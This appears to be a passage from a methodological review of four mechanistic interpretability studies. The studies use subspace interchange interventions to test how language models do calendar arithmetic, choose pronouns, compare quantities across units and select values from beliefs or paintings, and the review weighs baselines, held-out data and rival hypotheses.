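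All four labels differ, so a wrong answer is informative too. "June" would suggest that the swap did nothing, "October" that it moved the offset, and "April" that it copied the source's whole answer. "December" is correct only if the swap leaves the base's offset unchanged.

Feucht and colleagues chose the last token after trying whole-state patching. Copying the entire activation there at layer 15 transferred the offset of a weekday question in 81% of cases. Whole-state patching could not isolate the input day, because the offset reaches the last token first and any later patch copies both the offset and the day, so they needed a subspace to separate the two.

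They drew 4,096 random pairs per task from prompts that Llama answers correctly, and held out 512. They tried every k from 1 to 8, and up to 16 for hours and plain addition. The best k was usually the largest, so the sweep doesn't show how few dimensions would be enough. These are the best results at layer 18, in percent:

| Task | k | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
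|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 8 | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 8 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 14–16 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 15–16 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP block, the IIA for the input month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that this block combines the two inputs. The drop is also a useful control because it shows the same search on the same pairs can fail. In plain addition, the two numbers were already hard to separate before the block, so the causal model fits that task less well.

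The study does not report IIA for random subspaces. This matters less than usual, since a swap that does nothing matches the label only when the two months are the same, which happens in about one pair in twelve. The small number of prompts is a bigger concern. Llama answers 188 of the 288 month questions and 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly. The 70 weekday prompts make 4,900 ordered pairs, so if the researchers drew their 4,096 pairs with replacement, about half of the weekday test pairs would also have been in the training set. They had no other weekdays to test on, but they could have tested the subspaces on differently worded questions.

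The worked pair can't distinguish addition from movement around a circle, because both give the same four labels. Feucht and colleagues separated them by swapping between tasks. Copying the result of "six months after October" into a prompt like "3 + 5 =" should produce 16 if the model stores the sum, but not if it stores a position on the circle. They exchanged the output subspaces of both tasks together. More than 60% of the swaps from month questions produced the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high (116 instead of 16), and none produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September.

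The reverse swap also worked. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to produce "February", and such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. Probes also found no circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the others. This suggests that it doesn't add by moving around a circle, because going past December shouldn't then be any harder.

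The evidence is weaker for weekdays. Weekday sums came out four too high in addition prompts, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5. In a steering experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They acknowledge that they don't know which numbering Llama uses, and choosing one after seeing the results can make the match look better than it is.

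A separate experiment supports the shared mechanism without swaps. The researchers looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP block that write strongly into the output subspace for addition, and found 28, about 0.2% of the block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays (with offsets of up to one cycle for the calendar tasks). Accuracy also fell on questions with new wording. The evidence that the model uses addition for months and hours seems strong, though it covers only this one model.

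### Which pronoun a model repeats

Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they", mentions a customer as "she", and then returns to the technician. Trinley and colleagues wanted to know how models choose the next pronoun. They tested three hypotheses:

- Group binding: the model stores the technician together with "they" and retrieves both.
- Recency: it repeats the latest pronoun, "she".
- Stereotype: it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, often "he".

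The researchers ran Boundless DAS on six instruction-tuned models with one to thirteen billion parameters, at the position where the model answers. Each of three datasets had 14,400 pairs, with a fifth of them held out. The sources were meant to make two of the mechanisms agree, so that the remaining one stands out. For each mechanism, they kept the layer with the highest IIA on the evaluation data. They don't report the learned widths, so we can't tell whether a mechanism takes up ten directions or a thousand. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of best layers for OLMo-2 7B.

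The layer search supported all three hypotheses in every model. The best IIA in Llama-3.1 8B was 0.78 for group binding, 0.78 for recency and 0.74 for stereotype. After full training, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.00 depending on the model and dataset, and no hypothesis scored best overall. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the three mechanisms coexist.

These scores are hard to interpret without a random-subspace baseline. Qwen2.5-7B's stereotype IIA was between 0.95 and 1.00, but its stereotypical pronoun is "he" for nearly all of the 60 occupations. The model also favours "he" in general. In texts with a second person, it was right 91% of the time when the answer was "he" and 4% when it was "they". A subspace that pushed every answer toward "he" would score almost perfectly without carrying any information about occupations.

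The recency scores raise a similar question, because in each of the paper's example pairs, the label under recency is the pronoun that recency already predicts for the unaltered base. When a model follows recency on such a pair, its output matches the label even if the swap changes nothing.

A more informative test froze each trained subspace and applied it to all three datasets. These are the results for Gemma-2 9B:

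| Subspace trained for | Recency and stereotype differ from group binding | Group binding and stereotype differ from recency | Group binding and recency differ from stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group binding | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Stereotype | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Recency | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The recency subspace behaves very differently from the other two, which tend to rise and fall together. The other models mostly show a similar split. This test supports two groups better than three, although Trinley and colleagues describe all three subspaces as separable. Their experiments on attention heads also fit the two-group reading. In OLMo-2 1B, switching off 11 heads that retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off random heads lowered it by 7 points.

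They also combined the three mechanisms in a small model and report that it explains 91% to 99.5% of behaviour. These percentages measure the similarity between predicted and actual pronoun probabilities (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not the share of answers predicted correctly. Even an uninformative prediction can score high on this measure. If a model gives three pronouns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, predicting one third for each scores about 95%. They also fitted the combined model to whole-state patches, so it doesn't test the subspaces that DAS found.

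### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

To decide whether 110 cm is larger than 1.2 m, a model could convert both lengths to the same unit. It could also compare the numbers and the units separately. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tests these possibilities, mainly on Qwen3-4B-Base. With logarithms to base 10, the two separate differences are:

number difference = log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96

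unit difference = log 0.01 − log 1 = −2

The sum is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger.

Each test uses one base and two sources. The first source supplies the number difference and the second supplies the unit difference. For example, "400 m or 2 m" has a number difference of 2.30, and "3 cm or 7 m" has a unit difference of −2. Their sum is 0.30, so after both swaps the model should choose the first length in the base, 110 cm. Because the label depends only on the two sources, the test can show whether the two subspaces work together, but not whether swapping one of them preserves the base's value for the other.

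A map of layers and tokens pointed to the last token of the second unit. The study fixed each variable's size in advance at 512 dimensions, so the two subspaces take up 1,024 of the activation's 2,560 dimensions. It used 20,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones, half of which require a changed answer. The test examples are more independent here than in the calendar study because the numbers range from 0.001 to almost 10,000.

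At layer 20, three random seeds gave an IIA of 0.92 to 0.96. Random rotations scored about 0.5. So did the trained subspaces when the experimenters gave each one the wrong source, which shows that the two subspaces aren't interchangeable. The study also compared rival causal models with the same bases and target answers, and averaged the IIA over layers 18, 20 and 22:

| Variables in the causal model | IIA |
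|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 0.891 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.808 |
| Number difference and each unit | 0.805 |
| Each number and each unit | 0.777 |

The first hypothesis also scored highest in the other models, unit systems and prompt wordings that the study tried, though the study ran a new search each time instead of testing the subspaces it had already found. The other hypotheses still scored far above chance, so the results rank the hypotheses but don't show that the model lacks a common scale.

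The DAS result alone also doesn't justify the word "heuristics" in the title. Adding the exact number difference to the exact unit difference always gives the right answer, so a model that stored both precisely should not make mistakes. The evidence for a cruder method comes from a regression on the model's preferences. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, which number is larger and which unit is larger alone explained 76% of the variation in preference, while the exact difference between the quantities explained 2%. The model was also only 75% to 79% accurate on these comparisons.

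The study states that it doesn't rule out exact computation. The DAS result is evidence that number and unit differences are separately accessible, and the regression is evidence that the model uses them coarsely. A useful next step would be to swap one difference at a time and test whether its size matters or only its sign.

### Reality, paintings and beliefs

A text can describe a cup as blue in reality and green in a painting. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* investigates whether models use the same mechanism to select a value from a painting, a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation. The variable is the context from which the model should read the colour. The rival hypothesis is that models use a different mechanism for each type of context.

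The study trained subspaces at the token that names the object or asks about it, in layer 34 of Qwen2.5-3B, layer 19 of Pythia-2.8B and layer 13 of Falcon3-3B. Qwen's layer came from an earlier scan, and the other two came from a rule of thumb about depth. Four directions were enough for a perfect score in Qwen.

The baseline is puzzlingly high, though, because swapping a single random direction in Qwen already produced the alternative colour in 58% of cases. The study attributes this to leakage, meaning that some of the colour gets through whichever direction is swapped, but swapping one random direction out of 2,048 should hardly change the activation. The model may already have been likely to produce that colour before the swap, but the paper doesn't report the unaltered model's score, which would settle the question. The trained directions still clearly beat the baseline. In three further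 runs, a single trained direction averaged 0.96, compared with 0.56 for random directions.

The main test trains a subspace on one type of context, such as "if things were different", and applies it unchanged to others, such as "Alice believes". The result is a transfer index:

index = (score on the other type − random score) / (score on its own type − random score)

With k = 8, random subspaces scored 0.28 to 0.38, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four colours. Qwen's subspaces scored about 0.83 on other types and 1.00 on their own. Subtracting a random score of 0.33 from both gives a ratio of (0.83 − 0.33) / (1.00 − 0.33) = 0.75. The published averages of this ratio were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. All three were above the study's preset threshold of 0.7, although individual runs in Qwen and Falcon3 fell below it. Subspaces trained on the past also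 scored 0.81 to 0.90 on the future, which wasn't among the original types.

A subspace could pass this test by carrying the colour itself. To rule this out, the study used sources whose painting showed a different colour from the base's. If the source's painted cup is red and the base's is green, a subspace that carries "read from the painting" should produce green, and one that carries the colour should produce red. The source's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. The study reports this control for paintings, and it would be useful for every pair of types in the transfer test.

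This control is especially important for Qwen. The attention heads that write the colour to its output are in layers 31 to 33, so a swap at layer 34 may partly change an answer that the model has already retrieved. In Falcon3, the swap happens well before the corresponding heads, which are in layers 19 to 21. Falcon3's transfer is the weakest of the three, but it may be the cleanest evidence for a shared selection mechanism.

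In another experiment, a subspace that controls what a model reports about a value may not control what the model infers from it, even if it scores perfectly on the reports. The prompt gave a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the reported colour always did so but never changed the recipient. One trained to change the recipient always succeeded, and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The two were less separate in Falcon3, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run.

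### The checks side by side

| | Calendar | Pronouns | Quantities | Points of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of k | Best of a sweep, 8 to 16 | Learned, not reported | Fixed at 512 per variable | Sweep from 1 to 16, then 8 for transfer |
| Held-out pairs | Yes, but from the same few prompts | Yes, but also used to choose the layer | Yes, with new numbers | Yes |
| New wording or context | Only for the neurons | No | New searches only | Yes |
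| Random subspace | No | No | Yes, about 0.5 | Yes, 0.58 at k = 1 and 0.28 to 0.38 at k = 8 |
| Other variables unchanged | Yes, through the labels | Partly, by testing across datasets | No | Partly, by separating colour from context |
| Whole-state reference | Only to find the site | Only for the combined model | No | No |
| Rival algorithm | Yes, mostly through swaps between tasks | Yes, without a clear winner | Yes, three rivals | Yes, through transfer between types |

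None of the studies compares the size of a learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. This comparison would be most useful in the point-of-view study, where the objective rewards a higher probability of the new colour and Qwen's site is close to the output. In the calendar study, it would be easiest to interpret for the output month, because the label is the source's own answer. The quantity study would need a different test, since its label combines two sources.

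None of these studies reports a search on an untrained copy of the model either. This raises the most doubt about the pronoun study, which trains full rotations on sentences built from templates. Flexible training is less likely to explain the swaps between months and addition, because the researchers trained the two subspaces on separate tasks and never on the swap between them.
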